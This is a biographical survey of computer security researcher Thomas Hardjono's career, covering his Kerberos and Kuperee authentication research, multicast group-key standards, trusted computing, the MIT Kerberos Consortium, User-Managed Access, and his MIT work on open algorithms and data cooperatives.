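# Thomas Hardjono's career: from network security and Kerberos to identity for AI agents

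## Training in cryptography and early research on authentication and delegation, 1987 to 1996

Thomas Hardjono is a computer security researcher who works on identity, access and trust in networks. He trained in Australia, did research in Japan and at two Australian universities, and then held technical posts in the network security industry. He later led the Kerberos Consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which promotes the Kerberos login protocol, and became chief technology officer of MIT Connection Science, a research group.

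Hardjono's papers list his academic affiliations up to 1996. The Kerberos Consortium's *Thomas Hardjono, Technical Lead & Executive Director* lists his later posts in order but without years. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Director, MIT Trust*, he was at the Consortium for over five years. His Connection Science title appears in the Trusted Computing Group's *Thomas Hardjono* (2020) and in a conference speaker's note from May 2023, NDIA's *Dr Thomas Hardjono*.

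| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 1993 | ATR, a telecommunications research institute in Kyoto |
| 1994 to 1996 | University of Wollongong (Centre for Computer Security Research) and University of Western Sydney, Macarthur |
| Between 1996 and 2020 | Bay Networks, VeriSign, SignaCert, Wave Systems, then the MIT Kerberos Consortium as executive director |
| October 2020 and May 2023 | Chief technology officer, MIT Connection Science |

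Authentication, the subject of most of his early papers, means establishing who or what a party is. Authorization then determines what that party may do, such as read a file but not delete it. Delegation means that one party lets another act on its behalf, in a way that third parties can check.

All three usually depend on encryption, which comes in two kinds. With shared-key encryption, two parties must hold the same secret before they can talk. Public-key cryptography gives each party a published key and a matching secret key, so strangers need no secret in common. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978), an early report on the subject, states the rule: anyone may encrypt a message for A with A's public key, but only A can decrypt it. (Hardjono's papers from the 1990s often write "private key" where they mean a shared key. Today the phrase usually means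 the secret half of a public-key pair.)

### Education and database encryption

In 1987 Hardjono wrote his first thesis, an honours thesis at the University of Sydney titled *An Environment for the Emycin Shell*. It had little to do with cryptography or authentication. Emycin was an expert-system shell, a program that supplied the reasoning machinery for rule-based advice systems and let users write the rules. The University of Wollongong's *Research Students*, a list of the cryptographer Jennifer Seberry's students, names her as associate supervisor.

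Seberry then supervised his doctorate, according to the University of Wollongong's *PhD Students*. He completed it in 1991 at the University of New South Wales's college at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, with the thesis *Applications of cryptography for the security of database and distributed database systems*. They continued to work together after he graduated. DBLP's *Thomas Hardjono*, a bibliography of his computer science papers, has fifteen entries for 1990 to 1996, and Seberry co-authored nine of them.

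One of his first papers dealt with searching encrypted databases. Encrypting a database's records protects them from a thief but makes them harder to search, because the encrypted values are no longer in a useful order. Large databases find records through an index called a B-tree. Each node of the tree holds a sorted list of search keys, and each key comes with a pointer to a record and a pointer to the next node down. An earlier scheme by Bayer and Metzger encrypted whole nodes, so a search had to decrypt entries along the way. In the worst case, that takes log₂ n decryptions for a node with n entries, or about ten at each level of the tree if a node has 1,000 entries.

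Hardjono and Seberry (1990), in *Search Key Substitution in the Encipherment of B-Trees*, proposed encrypting only the pointers and disguising the search keys. The database can then compare disguised keys with little computation and decrypt only the pointers it needs. The simplest version multiplies each key by a secret number, divides the result by another and stores the remainder. With a multiplier of 7 and a divisor of 13, key 1 becomes 7, key 2 becomes 1, key 3 becomes 8 and key 4 becomes 2. The entries stay where they were, so searches over a range still work, but the stored numbers look out of order to a thief.

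They conceded that disguising keys is less secure than encrypting them. This version is much less secure, because anyone who knows the divisor and can match one disguised key to its original can usually work out the multiplier. They argued that a thief still cannot rebuild the tree because the pointers stay encrypted.

Two papers from this period moved from hiding data towards controlling who sees it. Hardjono and Seberry (1989), in *A multilevel encryption scheme for database security*, arranged database keys in a hierarchy and gave each user a key that served both to decrypt data and to check the user's clearance. Hardjono's *Record encryption in distributed databases* dealt with data spread over several sites, which shared one encryption parameter while each kept a second one secret. When data is stored on many machines, each machine has to identify the user before it can apply any clearance,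 which is the problem Kerberos addresses.

### The Kerberos ticket exchange

Kerberos came out of MIT's Project Athena in the 1980s. It rests on shared keys and on a trusted third party that vouches for users, so that a person need not have a separate secret for every service on the network. The third party has two halves, a Key Distribution Center and a ticket-granting server, which normally run side by side. A ticket is a time-limited encrypted record that a client (the program acting for the user) shows to a service as proof that the third party has vouched for it. Hardjono and Seberry (1994), in *Authentication via multi-service tickets in the Kuperee server*, summarized version 5 of the protocol in six steps:

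1. The client sends the Key Distribution Center its name and a request to reach the ticket-granting server.
2. The center makes a fresh session key and sends back two copies. It encrypts one under the client's own key. The other goes inside a ticket that the center encrypts under the ticket-granting server's key, so the client can carry the ticket but cannot read it.
3. The client forwards the ticket, along with the name of the service it wants and an authenticator. The authenticator contains the client's name, its network address and the time, encrypted under the session key.
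4. The ticket-granting server opens the ticket, finds the session key inside and uses it to check the authenticator. It then makes a second session key. One copy goes to the client and the other into a service ticket, which has a shorter lifetime and which only the chosen service can open.
5. The client sends the service that ticket with a new authenticator, and the service checks them in the same way.
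6. If the client wants proof that the service is genuine, the service adds one to the timestamp and returns it encrypted under the second session key.

The user's own key never crosses the network, but the central servers must keep a copy of every key they share. An intruder who breaks into these servers can pose as any user whose key they store. Hardjono and Seberry started from this problem.

### Kuperee

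Their alternative, Kuperee, is named after a giant black kangaroo in Aboriginal Dreamtime stories. It keeps the participants and steps of Kerberos but replaces the shared keys with a public-key system that Seberry had designed with Yuliang Zheng. The central servers hold only users' public keys, so a break-in does not reveal their secrets.

The arithmetic is short. Everyone agrees on a number g and a large prime, and does all multiplication modulo that prime. Each party picks a secret number and publishes g raised to that power. Write c, s and t for the secrets of the client, the service and the ticket server, and C, S and T for their public keys, so that C = g^c and so on. To issue a ticket, the ticket server picks a random number k and encrypts the ticket under the key

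r = (C·S)^(t+k).

The ticket server sends the client the encrypted ticket and the value K = g^k. The client computes its authenticator, (T·K)^c, and sends it to the service with the ticket and K. The service computes (T·K)^s and multiplies it by the authenticator to get r, which opens the ticket. Neither the client nor the service can open the ticket alone, a property that Hardjono and Seberry described as the ticket server binding the two together.

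The protection against break-ins has a limit. Clifford Neuman, a co-author of the 1988 paper on Kerberos, discussed it in an Internet-Draft (a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force) about adding public keys to Kerberos. An intruder in the central server does not learn users' private keys, which makes recovery much easier, but can still impersonate any user by creating tickets. The same is true of Kuperee. The client's authenticator, (T·K)^c, equals C^(t+k), so an intruder who has stolen t can compute it without knowing c.

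The 1994 paper takes its title from a ticket that works at several services. With ordinary tickets, a client that needs a file server, a mail server and a print server has to contact the ticket server three times. After the two opening messages, each service takes a request to the ticket server, a reply and a message to the service, for a total of eleven messages. With a multi-service ticket, the client names all three services in one request, gets one reply and then contacts each service, which reduces the total to seven. The client can also start work on all three in parallel, and a temporary failure of the ticket server matters less.

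The ticket server encrypts the ticket under a key that combines all four public keys, r = (C·F·M·P)^(t+k), where F, M and P belong to the file, mail and print servers. No single service can supply all the missing factors, so the ticket server also sends the client three "selectors", one for each service, containing the contributions of the other two. The selector for the mail server is (F·P)^(t+k). The mail server multiplies it by the client's authenticator and its own contribution to get r.

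Kuperee requires raising numbers of more than 512 bits to large powers, which was slow in 1994. Kerberos avoids this altogether. Issuing the three-service ticket takes five such operations: one for K, one for r and one for each selector. Three separate Kuperee tickets would take six. However, the multi-service reply grows by one large number for every service on the list, and the client must specify in advance which services it will use. Hardjono and Seberry gave no timings, but suggested that later versions might add shared-key encryption to improve performance.

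The design also weakens security, as the formulas show. A Kerberos authenticator contains the current time, so an old copy soon becomes invalid. The Kuperee authenticator depends only on T, K and c, so it is the same for all three services and on every visit. Because the selectors are sent unencrypted, an eavesdropper who copied the ticket server's reply and the client's message to the file server would have every value needed to contact the mail server as the client. The only remaining checks would be the network address and the lifetime written in the ticket.

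Hardjono and Seberry based their security argument on the Zheng–Seberry cryptosystem, which its designers had shown to resist attackers who can get encrypted messages of their choice decrypted. That result supports the security of the ticket's encryption but does not establish that the exchange of messages around the ticket is sound.

They also extended the scheme to networks with many ticket servers arranged in a tree, each responsible for its own domain. If each server holds only the keys of its immediate neighbours in the tree, a client requesting a distant service must contact every server on the path up to a common ancestor and down again. Three servers are enough at any depth if each holds the keys of all its ancestors and descendants, but every key change must then reach many more machines.

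Hardjono, Zheng and Seberry presented similar work in *Kerbie* (1994) at a conference in Barcelona that June. In the abstract, they argue that Kerberos-type protocols offer more when built on public-key cryptography, and they list the same two extensions, tickets for several services and a hierarchy of domains. DBLP lists their paper at that conference as *Kuperee: An Approach to Authentication using Public Keys*, so Kerbie and Kuperee may be two names for one design.

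Ding and Horster (1996) criticized Kuperee over ten pages in an operating systems journal, in *Why the Kuperee Authentication System Fails*. By then its designers largely agreed. In *Replicating the Kuperee authentication server for increased security and reliability*, again written with Seberry, Hardjono (1996) admitted that the original had deficiencies "noticeable soon after the design was published" and was "unreasonably complicated". He had already written a simplified version in December 1994. The 1996 version restores the authenticator's timestamp, and its messages carry nonces, single-use numbers that expose replays.

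In the 1996 paper, Hardjono and Seberry also addressed the weakness of relying on one central server. The Key Distribution Center splits each session secret into shares and gives one to each of several ticket servers. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can supply enough shares for the service to rebuild the secret, and an intruder has to break into three machines instead of one. Hardjono and Seberry treated the client as the least trusted party, so it never sees the secret.

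The center generates the secrets and certifies everyone's public keys, and the two authors acknowledged that it needs as much trust as a server that holds users' private keys. Replication protects the ticket servers but leaves the center, the most sensitive machine, as exposed as before. Neither of the two Kuperee papers reports a deployment or a measurement on a running network. Both present designs and arguments for them, and the first design failed within two years.

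### Delegating tasks: the ATR papers

Before Kuperee, Hardjono had worked at ATR in Kyoto on delegation, where one party requests access on another's behalf. *Secure delegation of tasks in distributed systems* (Hardjono, Chikaraishi and Ohta, 1993) distinguishes rights-delegation, which passes on only access rights, from task-delegation, which passes on a task. For example, a manager can lend an assistant the key to the filing cabinet, or can ask the assistant to file the March accounts. The key opens every drawer, whatever the manager intended, while the request states what the access is for. This office example is only an illustration, since the paper's abstract mentions examples "from the human world and from the realm of computers" but doesn't give them. The abstract also doesn't explain how a computer would detect that a delegate had strayed from its task.

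They proposed a "1-phase certification server", which lets one machine on a network securely delegate a task to another. The abstract shortens the name to "2PCS", so one of the two digits is presumably a mistake. According to the abstract, the server is a hybrid of two types, one of which is the authentication server, which uses shared keys. The other is probably the certification server, which uses public keys in the distinction that Hardjono and Seberry made between the two types a year later.

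Hardjono and colleagues proposed the new component for TRON, a Japanese project to build a common family of operating systems, with BTRON for workstations and CTRON for servers. The component could stand alone and control access to file servers and other servers, or its function could be built into each existing server. They thought the standalone version would be easier to manage because the cryptographic keys would stay in one place. Hardjono later tried to break up this same concentration of secrets with replicated ticket servers. The abstract describes the proposal as a possible step towards security in TRON and doesn't mention a working installation.

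With Ohta alone he published a second paper, *Secure end-to-end delegations in distributed systems*, in the journal *Computer Communications* in 1994. Ding, Horster and Petersen used some of its terms in *A new approach for delegation using hierarchical delegation tokens* (1996), which shares two authors with the critique of Kuperee. They described delegation as a path in which A authorizes B, B passes the authority to C, and C approaches a server S. A is the "originator", C is the "executor" and S enforces the decision. They credited "executor" to Hardjono and Ohta. For "originator" they cited the same paper and a 1991 paper by Varadharajan, Allen and Black, so Hardjono did not coin that term.

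S sees only the last link of the path. Ding and colleagues required any scheme to let S verify that the delegation began with A and that everyone in between had authority to act. Signing a separate token for each link does not meet these requirements. If A trusts B but not C, while another user trusts both, an attacker can take A's token for B, attach the token that B gave C on the other user's behalf, and present a chain from A to C that A never approved. The remedies they reviewed all tie each token to the one before it, for instance by placing the earlier token, or its signature, inside the later one.

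They then sorted earlier delegation schemes by whether authority depends on possession of a secret key or on a named identity. They included Neuman's extension to Kerberos and the work of Varadharajan and colleagues, but not Hardjono and Ohta's mechanism.

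## Industry posts, Internet standards and the MIT Kerberos Consortium

By June 1999 Hardjono had moved from university research to Nortel, a Canadian maker of network equipment that had recently bought Bay Networks. The title page of Hardjono's *IP Multicast Security* (1999) lists him at Nortel's Bay Architecture Lab. The IESG's *WG ACTION* (2001), a February notice from the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), still lists a Nortel email address for him. Baugher, Weis and colleagues' *The Group Domain of Interpretation* (2003), which he co-wrote, lists him at VeriSign in July 2003. VeriSign sold digital certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a named owner.

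According to his Kerberos Consortium biography, he spent five years at VeriSign as Principal Scientist and Director in the chief technology officer's office. If so, he left between early 2006 and mid-2008. He then became chief technology officer of the start-up SignaCert, and later Principal Scientist at Wave Systems. He had an MIT address by October 2011, when the RFC Editor's *RFC 6407 on The Group Domain of Interpretation* (2011) announced a new version of the 2003 document.

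Hardjono's biographies from the IBM Center for The Business of Government and the Trusted Computing Group both list him as a Distinguished Engineer at Bay Networks and mention chief technology officer roles at "several start-ups". The Consortium's biography omits the Bay Networks title and names only one such role, at SignaCert. At Wave he worked in the chief technology officer's office but did not hold the post. There may have been other start-ups, but none of the three biographies names one. All three are probably based on his own account, including the Consortium's totals of over 50 papers and 19 patents.

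### Group keys for multicast

Hardjono's main standards work in these years was on multicast, a way to send the same data to many receivers at once. The sender transmits one copy, and routers duplicate it where the paths to the receivers divide. A machine joins a group by notifying its nearest router, which does not pass on the machine's identity. Groups can therefore grow to tens of thousands of members, but the sender does not know which machines are receiving the data.

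A pay-per-view broadcaster has to encrypt its programmes, and it gives every subscriber the same key, called the group key. When a subscriber cancels, the broadcaster cannot retrieve the key stored on the subscriber's machine, so it has to change the key for everyone else.

Baugher and colleagues specified a protocol for this, the Group Domain of Interpretation (GDOI). A key server checks who may join and hands out two kinds of key. A traffic key encrypts the data itself, and a key-encrypting key protects later messages that deliver new keys. A member joins in five steps:

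1. The member and the server authenticate each other and set up an encrypted channel.
2. The member sends the group's identifier and a nonce.
3. The server replies with its own nonce and the group's policy, such as which encryption algorithm to use. It does not send any keys yet.
4. The member returns a short digest computed from both nonces and a secret from step 1, which shows that the request is not a replay. Some groups also require a certificate signed by the group's owner.
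5. The server sends the keys and a sequence number, so that the member can later reject out-of-date key messages.

From then on, the server can change the traffic key with a single signed message to the whole group, encrypted under the key-encrypting key. This does not work when someone leaves, because the departing member also holds the key-encrypting key and can read the message. The server could instead send the new key to each remaining member separately, but in a group of 1,024 that means 1,023 encrypted copies every time one member leaves.

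A tree of keys reduces the number. Take eight members, A to H. Each has a key of its own. Each pair (AB, CD, EF and GH) shares a key, each half (ABCD and EFGH) shares another, and the whole group shares a top key, which serves as the key-encrypting key. H therefore holds four keys. When H leaves, the server replaces the three that H shared with others and sends out five encrypted keys:

- the new GH key, encrypted under G's own key
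- the new EFGH key, encrypted once under the EF key and once under the new GH key
- the new top key, encrypted once under the ABCD key and once under the new EFGH key

Separate messages to the seven remaining members would have needed only slightly more encrypted keys, but the tree saves more in larger groups. With n members, it needs 2 log₂ n − 1 encrypted keys, or 19 for a group of 1,024. The drawback is that each member of that group has to store 11 keys instead of two.

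GDOI encrypts the whole message under the old top key, which H still has, so H can open this outer layer but cannot decrypt the five keys inside. A new traffic key in the same message would have no inner layer, so H could read it. Baugher and colleagues therefore required the server to send new traffic keys in a second message, encrypted under the new top key. The server can also change the keys when someone joins, so a new subscriber cannot decrypt programmes recorded earlier.

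In his 1999 report, Hardjono credited the tree to work that other researchers had published the year before. The tree is optional in GDOI.

Changing the group key does not help a receiver tell which member sent a packet. Authentication with that key alone shows only that the sender is a member, so any subscriber could forge a packet from the broadcaster. A digital signature on each packet would identify the sender, but in 1999 Hardjono noted that public-key algorithms in software were typically "several magnitudes slower" than shared-key ones. He called fast authentication of the sender an open problem.

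### Three RFCs and a working group

Hardjono's name is on three RFCs, the documents in the IETF's permanent series, according to the IETF's Datatracker, its public database of documents.

| RFC | Date | Authors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3547 | July 2003 | Baugher, Weis, Hardjono, Harney | Standards track, replaced by RFC 6407 |
| 3740 | March 2004 | Hardjono, Weis | Informational |
| 6407 | October 2011 | Weis, Rowles, Hardjono | Standards track, replaced by RFC 9838 |

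He is first author only of RFC 3740, *The Multicast Group Security Architecture* (Hardjono and Weis, 2004), an overview that sets no standard. It divides the subject into handling data, managing keys and setting policy. An earlier draft that Hardjono worked on at Nortel had the same division, and the 2001 notice named that draft as the basis for the architecture document.

Hardjono and Weis also described a version for very large groups, in which several key servers authenticate one another and give all members the same keys. This 2004 design spreads the work among the servers, but each one still handles the full group keys, so an intruder needs to break into only one to get them. Hardjono's replicated ticket servers of 1996 had split up the secret as well as the work.

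Weis, Rowles and Hardjono (2011) updated GDOI under the same title. In 2025, Smyslov and Weis replaced that version with *Group Key Management Using the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)*. GDOI depended on the first version of the Internet Key Exchange protocol, which the IETF had retired by then. The replacement still follows the 2004 architecture. Brian Weis of Cisco co-wrote all four documents, and their author lists do not show who contributed which part.

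Hardjono also co-chaired the IETF's multicast security working group, which produced the three RFCs. He and Ran Canetti of IBM were its first chairs when it formed in February 2001. At a meeting that March, Canetti said the group would begin with the case of a single sender, according to the IETF's *Minutes of MSEC WG Meeting* (2001). The IESG's *WG Action* (2003) added groups with many senders and designs with several key servers to the group's work. Hardjono was still co-chair in August 2003, but Lakshminath Dondeti had replaced him by March 2005, according to the IETF's *Multicast Security (msec)*.

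The group was originally due to finish or choose new work by December 2002, but it did not close until October 2011, the date on the IETF's *Multicast Security* (2011). In the closing notice, *WG Action*, the IETF thanks four co-chairs by name but not Hardjono. This looks like an oversight, since the notices of 2001 and 2003 both list him as a chair.

### Three security books

The Consortium biography's figure of three books can be confirmed, and two of them came out in 2003. One, *Fundamentals of computer security* (Pieprzyk, Hardjono and Seberry, 2003), is a 677-page textbook based on a decade of classes at several Australian universities. Seberry had been Hardjono's doctoral supervisor.

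He wrote the other two with Dondeti, then a research engineer at Nortel. The first, *Multicast and Group Security* (Artech House, 2003), surveys the field in which both men were writing standards. The publisher advertises it as the work of "the leading developer of the standards" without specifying which of the two it means. The book covers key trees, sender authentication and the security of multicast routing, with applications including stock-market data and television.

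Dondeti and Hardjono moved to wireless networks in *Security in Wireless LANs and MANs* (2005), which covers the flaws in WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption scheme, and its successors, then the problem of authenticating users who roam between networks. The publisher's page also lists Hardjono at VeriSign, but it repeats the 2003 author notes word for word, so it is weak evidence that he was still there in 2005.

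### Trusted computing

A key server can authenticate a machine even if someone has tampered with the machine's software. SignaCert and Wave Systems both worked on trusted computing, which addresses this problem with a chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that keeps a record of the software a computer loads.

The chip has registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend them, by this rule:

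new value = H(old value, H(program))

H is a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. When the computer starts, the first code to run computes the next program's fingerprint, extends the register with it and then runs that program, which does the same for the next. Each register value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious software that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

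To check the machine, a remote server sends it a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The server then compares the register values with those it expects from approved software. The values will not match if someone has replaced part of the operating system.

The signature can prove which programs the machine recorded as it loaded them, and in what order, but not that those programs are free of bugs or that no attacker has taken one over since. The method also relies on the first piece of code, which nothing checks. Because every software update changes the fingerprints, the server needs a current list of acceptable ones.

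Companies therefore need a common way to describe and exchange this information. The Infrastructure Work Group of the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry standards body, works on this task. According to the TCG's *Infrastructure*, the work group sets conventions for information "useful in making trust decisions". For example, the TCG's *TCG TNC Architecture for Interoperability Specification* describes how a network can examine a computer's measurements before letting it connect.

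The Consortium biography describes Hardjono as author and editor of the work group's architecture specification. It calls him the work group's past chair in one place and a former co-chair in another. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Infrastructure Work Group Reference Architecture for Interoperability Specification (Part 1)*, the specification is meant to help systems that contain the group's technology work together.

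### The MIT Kerberos Consortium

MIT set up the Kerberos Consortium in September 2007 because demand for work on Kerberos had outgrown its budget. According to the consortium's *About The Kerberos Consortium*, the university could pay for the work it needed itself, but not for everything that software companies and their customers wanted. MIT asked them to contribute, and planned to spend most of the money on engineers. The software would remain free and open source.

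The consortium's founding sponsors were Google, Sun Microsystems, Centrify, TeamF1, the Financial Services Technology Consortium, Stanford University and the University of Michigan, with further support from Apple, according to MIT News' *MIT launches Kerberos Consortium*. By April 2008, Microsoft, NASA, the US Department of Defense and six more universities had joined, according to MIT News' *Microsoft joins MIT Kerberos Consortium*.

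Stephen Buckley was the Consortium's first executive director and still held the post when Microsoft joined. Hardjono took over later, but none of his biographies gives the date. His MIT address of October 2011 shows only that he was at the university by then. The Consortium's page lists him as Technical Lead and Executive Director, but he may not have received both titles at once.

He managed relations with the sponsors. The IBM Center's biography credits him with promoting Kerberos on mobile platforms, cloud services and connected devices, but names no products that adopted it. One of his Internet-Drafts covered a general format for the authorization data that Microsoft puts in Kerberos tickets, two covered the use of Camellia, a Japanese cipher, and one linked Kerberos to OAuth, a newer protocol for web services. None became an RFC with his name on it.

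The Trusted Computing Group's biography goes further, crediting him with helping to make Kerberos the world's "most ubiquitously deployed authentication protocol". But MIT was already calling Kerberos the most widely deployed system of its kind in September 2007, while Buckley was in charge. MIT had released the software in 1987, the IETF had standardized the protocol in 1993, and Microsoft had included it in Windows since Windows 2000. In an FAQ written around its launch, the MIT Kerberos Consortium estimated that well over 100 million people used Kerberos. It already came installed on every Windows and Mac computer, though people normally used it only if their employer or university did.

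Hardjono therefore cannot have been instrumental in the original spread of Kerberos. He may have helped to maintain it and extend it to new devices, but the biographies give no figures for that. The founders had also hoped that consumers would use Kerberos to log in to services across the public Internet, but web services came to rely mainly on protocols built on OAuth 2.0 for this.

### OAuth 2.0 and User-Managed Access

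OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service limited access to data held by another. Suppose Alice wants a printing company to print pictures she keeps on a photo site. If she gave the company her password, it could open everything in her account. With OAuth, the company sends her browser to the photo site's authorization server, along with a description of the access it wants. Alice logs in there and approves the request, so the company never sees her password.

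The authorization server then sends her browser back to the company with a short-lived code. The company exchanges the code for an access token and presents the token to the server that stores the pictures. That server releases only what the token covers.

In this exchange Alice is present to approve the request, and the printing company is working for her. Sharing data with another person is harder, particularly if the data is on several sites with separate settings. User-Managed Access (UMA) extends OAuth to cover this case. Suppose Alice has medical records at a clinic and exercise data with a fitness company, and wants her doctor, Bob, to see parts of both:

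1. Alice connects the clinic and the fitness company to one authorization server, and each registers the data it holds about her.
2. She sets rules on that server. One might allow Bob to read her blood tests until June.
3. Bob's software requests the blood tests from the clinic, without a token.
4. The clinic obtains a "permission ticket" from the authorization server and passes it to Bob's software. Unlike a Kerberos ticket, it proves nothing about Bob and only identifies the data he requested.
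5. Bob's software takes the ticket to the authorization server and supplies evidence of who he is, such as a login from a provider that the server accepts.
6. If the evidence satisfies Alice's rules, the server issues an access token. The clinic checks the token and releases the tests.

Alice does not have to be online when Bob makes his request, and she can later withdraw his access to both sets of data in one place. The risk, as with Kerberos, is that an intruder who takes over the authorization server could open all the data it controls. UMA also cannot control copies that Bob has already downloaded.

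The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, developed UMA. The Consortium biography calls Hardjono an "active contributor" to the UMA working group, but his Internet-Drafts suggest a larger role. Two drafts, on UMA's core protocol and on registering resources, have names that begin with "draft-hardjono", and by IETF custom the surname is normally the lead author's. Three related drafts carry the name of Eve Maler, who led the Kantara group. They include the later two-part version of UMA, which separates granting access from linking the authorization server to the sites that hold the data. All five drafts expired without becoming RFCs, so UMA is a Kantara specification, not an IETF standard.

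## MIT Connection Science: data sharing, books and digital assets

MIT Connection Science is a university-wide research programme. Alex Pentland, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, founded it (MIT Sloan, 2020) and directs it (MIT Press). His work there with Hardjono is mainly on ways to learn from personal data without handing it over.

Hardjono probably moved from the Kerberos Consortium to MIT Connection Science between 2013 and 2016, though none of his biographies dates the move. He took over at the Consortium after April 2008 and stayed for over five years, so he cannot have left before the spring of 2013. By July 2016 he was writing with Pentland. That month, *Towards the Internet of Trusted Data* (Pentland, Shrier and colleagues, 2016), with Hardjono as third of four authors, summarized recommendations to a White House commission on cybersecurity, after a meeting at MIT with executives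 from AT&T, IBM, MasterCard and Qualcomm and with two US government departments.

Hardjono has been chief technology officer of MIT Connection Science while also holding a post at the MIT Trust::Data Consortium, which is part of Connection Science. The IBM Center for The Business of Government calls him the consortium's director, while MIT Sloan and the Trusted Computing Group, both in 2020, call him its technical director. MIT Press combines the two posts as "Technology Director". These look like loose descriptions of the same jobs, not promotions. Two Internet-Drafts from July and September 2026 still give his affiliation only as MIT, so they don't show whether he still holds either post.

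### Open algorithms

Removing names from personal records does not make them anonymous. Someone who knows a few places a person visited, and when, can often pick out that person's phone in a location database. An organization that hands over a copy of such data also loses control of it.

Hardjono and Pentland (2017), in *Open Algorithms for Identity Federation*, proposed leaving the data where it is and sending the question to it. They called this approach Open Algorithms, or OPAL. Suppose a city planner wants to know how many people commute from the Northside district to the harbour, and a phone company has the location records. The exchange would work like this:

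1. The company publishes a list of algorithms that it has checked for bias and privacy risks. Each entry has an identifier, a description and perhaps a price.
2. The planner chooses one that counts people who spend their nights in one district and their working days in another, then signs a request for it and sends it to the company.
3. The company checks the signature and the planner's identity, and runs the algorithm on its own records.
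4. The company signs the result, a total of 4,210 people, and returns it.

The planner can now design a bus route without seeing anyone's movements. Several data holders can also form a network, vet algorithms together and use a gateway to send each query to the right member.

A total can still reveal something about one person. Suppose the planner asks for the same count again without one farmhouse at the edge of Northside, and gets 4,209. If only one customer lives in the farmhouse, the planner now knows that this customer works at the harbour. Each answer was safe by itself, and a rule against reporting on small groups would have allowed both.

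Hardjono and Pentland let a data holder refuse to answer if it detects several related queries. Such queries are hard to detect when they arrive weeks apart, or from two organizations that share their results. Another common defence is to add a small random error to every answer, so that 4,210 might come back as 4,203. The error is large enough to hide one person but too small to matter when planning a bus route. But anyone who repeats the query many times can average out the errors, so the data holder also has to limit the number of queries.

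OPAL also requires explicit consent from the people whose data an algorithm uses, and they can withdraw it later. For a phone company, this could mean asking millions of customers to approve a commuting query. If many of them refuse or ignore the request, the total will be too low. The planner also has to trust the company's result, because the signature proves where the number came from but not that it is correct.

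Hardjono joined this research after it had started. OPAL grew out of about a decade of projects in Pentland's group at the Media Lab, including openPDS, which let people keep their data in a personal store and share only "safe answers". Wladawsky-Berger (2022), who had worked with both men on the 2016 report, credits OPAL to Pentland "and his students and collaborators". In October 2017 Hardjono and Pentland could cite only small trials in narrow fields. The MIT Media Lab's *OPAL 4 Health* later listed clinical trials, urgent care and clinical intervention as medical uses.

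Their 2017 paper added a link to identity, Hardjono's own field. When someone logs in to a shop through an account with another company, that company usually passes on a few fixed facts, such as a name and an email address. Hardjono and Pentland argued that these facts are of little use to the shop. They wanted companies to share vetted algorithms instead, so that a lender, for example, could ask whether an applicant's income has been steady without seeing any bank statements.

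Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland (2019) applied the idea to firms that transfer cryptocurrency and other virtual assets for customers. International rules against money laundering require these firms to know who is sending and receiving the assets, but other institutions hold much of that information. Under their proposal, an intermediary would run vetted algorithms on the institutions' data and give the firm a signed statement about the customer.

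### Data cooperatives

OPAL protects people's data but gives them little say over who uses it or who profits. In *Data Cooperatives*, Pentland, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) proposed that people pool their data in organizations they own. They wrote the white paper with staff of the MIT Federal Credit Union and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. They compared the control of data by a few companies to the power of industrialists and bankers a century earlier, which workers and savers had countered by forming unions and credit unions.

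That May, Hardjono and Pentland (2019) worked out the details in a paper with the same main title. A data cooperative has a fiduciary duty to its members, a legal obligation to put their interests first. Each member keeps copies of their data in a personal store and can delete items or suspend access. The cooperative runs vetted algorithms across the stores, following the OPAL rules.

Their example is ride-share drivers. A driver who earns $21 an hour cannot tell whether that is normal for the area. If several hundred drivers pool their records, the cooperative can tell them the average earnings for each route and time of day, which they can use to bargain. Members can also bargain as buyers. Mutual Interest's *One of the world's most cited computer scientists wants cooperatives to be* gives the example of a credit union that finds out which members regularly buy cat food and negotiates a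 lower price for them.

Hardjono and Pentland thought credit unions could take on this role. Almost 100 million Americans belong to one, and credit unions already hold their members' financial data under a legal charter. Many small ones share software suppliers, so Hardjono and Pentland expected that adoption could be "surprisingly quick and easy". Six years later, however, the survey *Data Cooperatives* (2025) lists coordination, growth and keeping members engaged as the main challenges.

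They also wanted cooperatives to do some of the work of credit bureaus such as Equifax. A member who needed a car loan, for example, would ask the cooperative to analyse five years of their income and spending. The cooperative would then sign a short statement of the result, valid for a limited time and only for that loan. They proposed User-Managed Access to handle consent, partly because it can also bind the cloud company that runs the lender's software to the terms of use.

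This suits the borrower better than the lender. The cooperative owes its duty to the borrower, who can delete records of missed payments before the analysis begins. A credit bureau gets its data from lenders, and borrowers cannot simply remove it. The cooperative's signature makes it answerable for the statement but does not prove the data was complete, so lenders would probably want a separate guarantee.

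### Trusted Data and Building the New Economy

Hardjono, Shrier and Pentland edited *Trusted Data: A New Framework for Identity and Data Sharing*, which MIT Press published in 2019. It is a revised and expanded edition of *Trust::Data*, from 2016. *Trusted Data* develops the argument, made in the 2016 report to the White House commission, that existing ways of managing identity and security no longer work well when most transactions are digital. Hardjono and Pentland wrote the fourth chapter, on open algorithms.

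Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono (2021), in *Building the New Economy*, treat data as a form of capital, like money or machinery, and object that too few people control it. They propose data cooperatives, open algorithms and currencies based on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Alexander Lipton is a mathematician who had been a managing director at Bank of America. Hardjono co-wrote at least three of the fourteen chapters, on trusted data and AI, links between blockchain networks, and the exchange of virtual assets, according to the table of contents from the bookseller Fishpond.

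The editors had released a draft in 2020, and the AI researcher Lan (Vivien) Zou reviewed it in AIhub's *Book review* (2020). Zou found the book "well worth a read", particularly for its broad view of what technology can offer society. On the health chapter, Zou warned that collecting medical data on a large scale would raise ethical, legal and social problems. Most of the review summarizes individual chapters, and Zou does not examine whether the proposed systems would work or people would join them.

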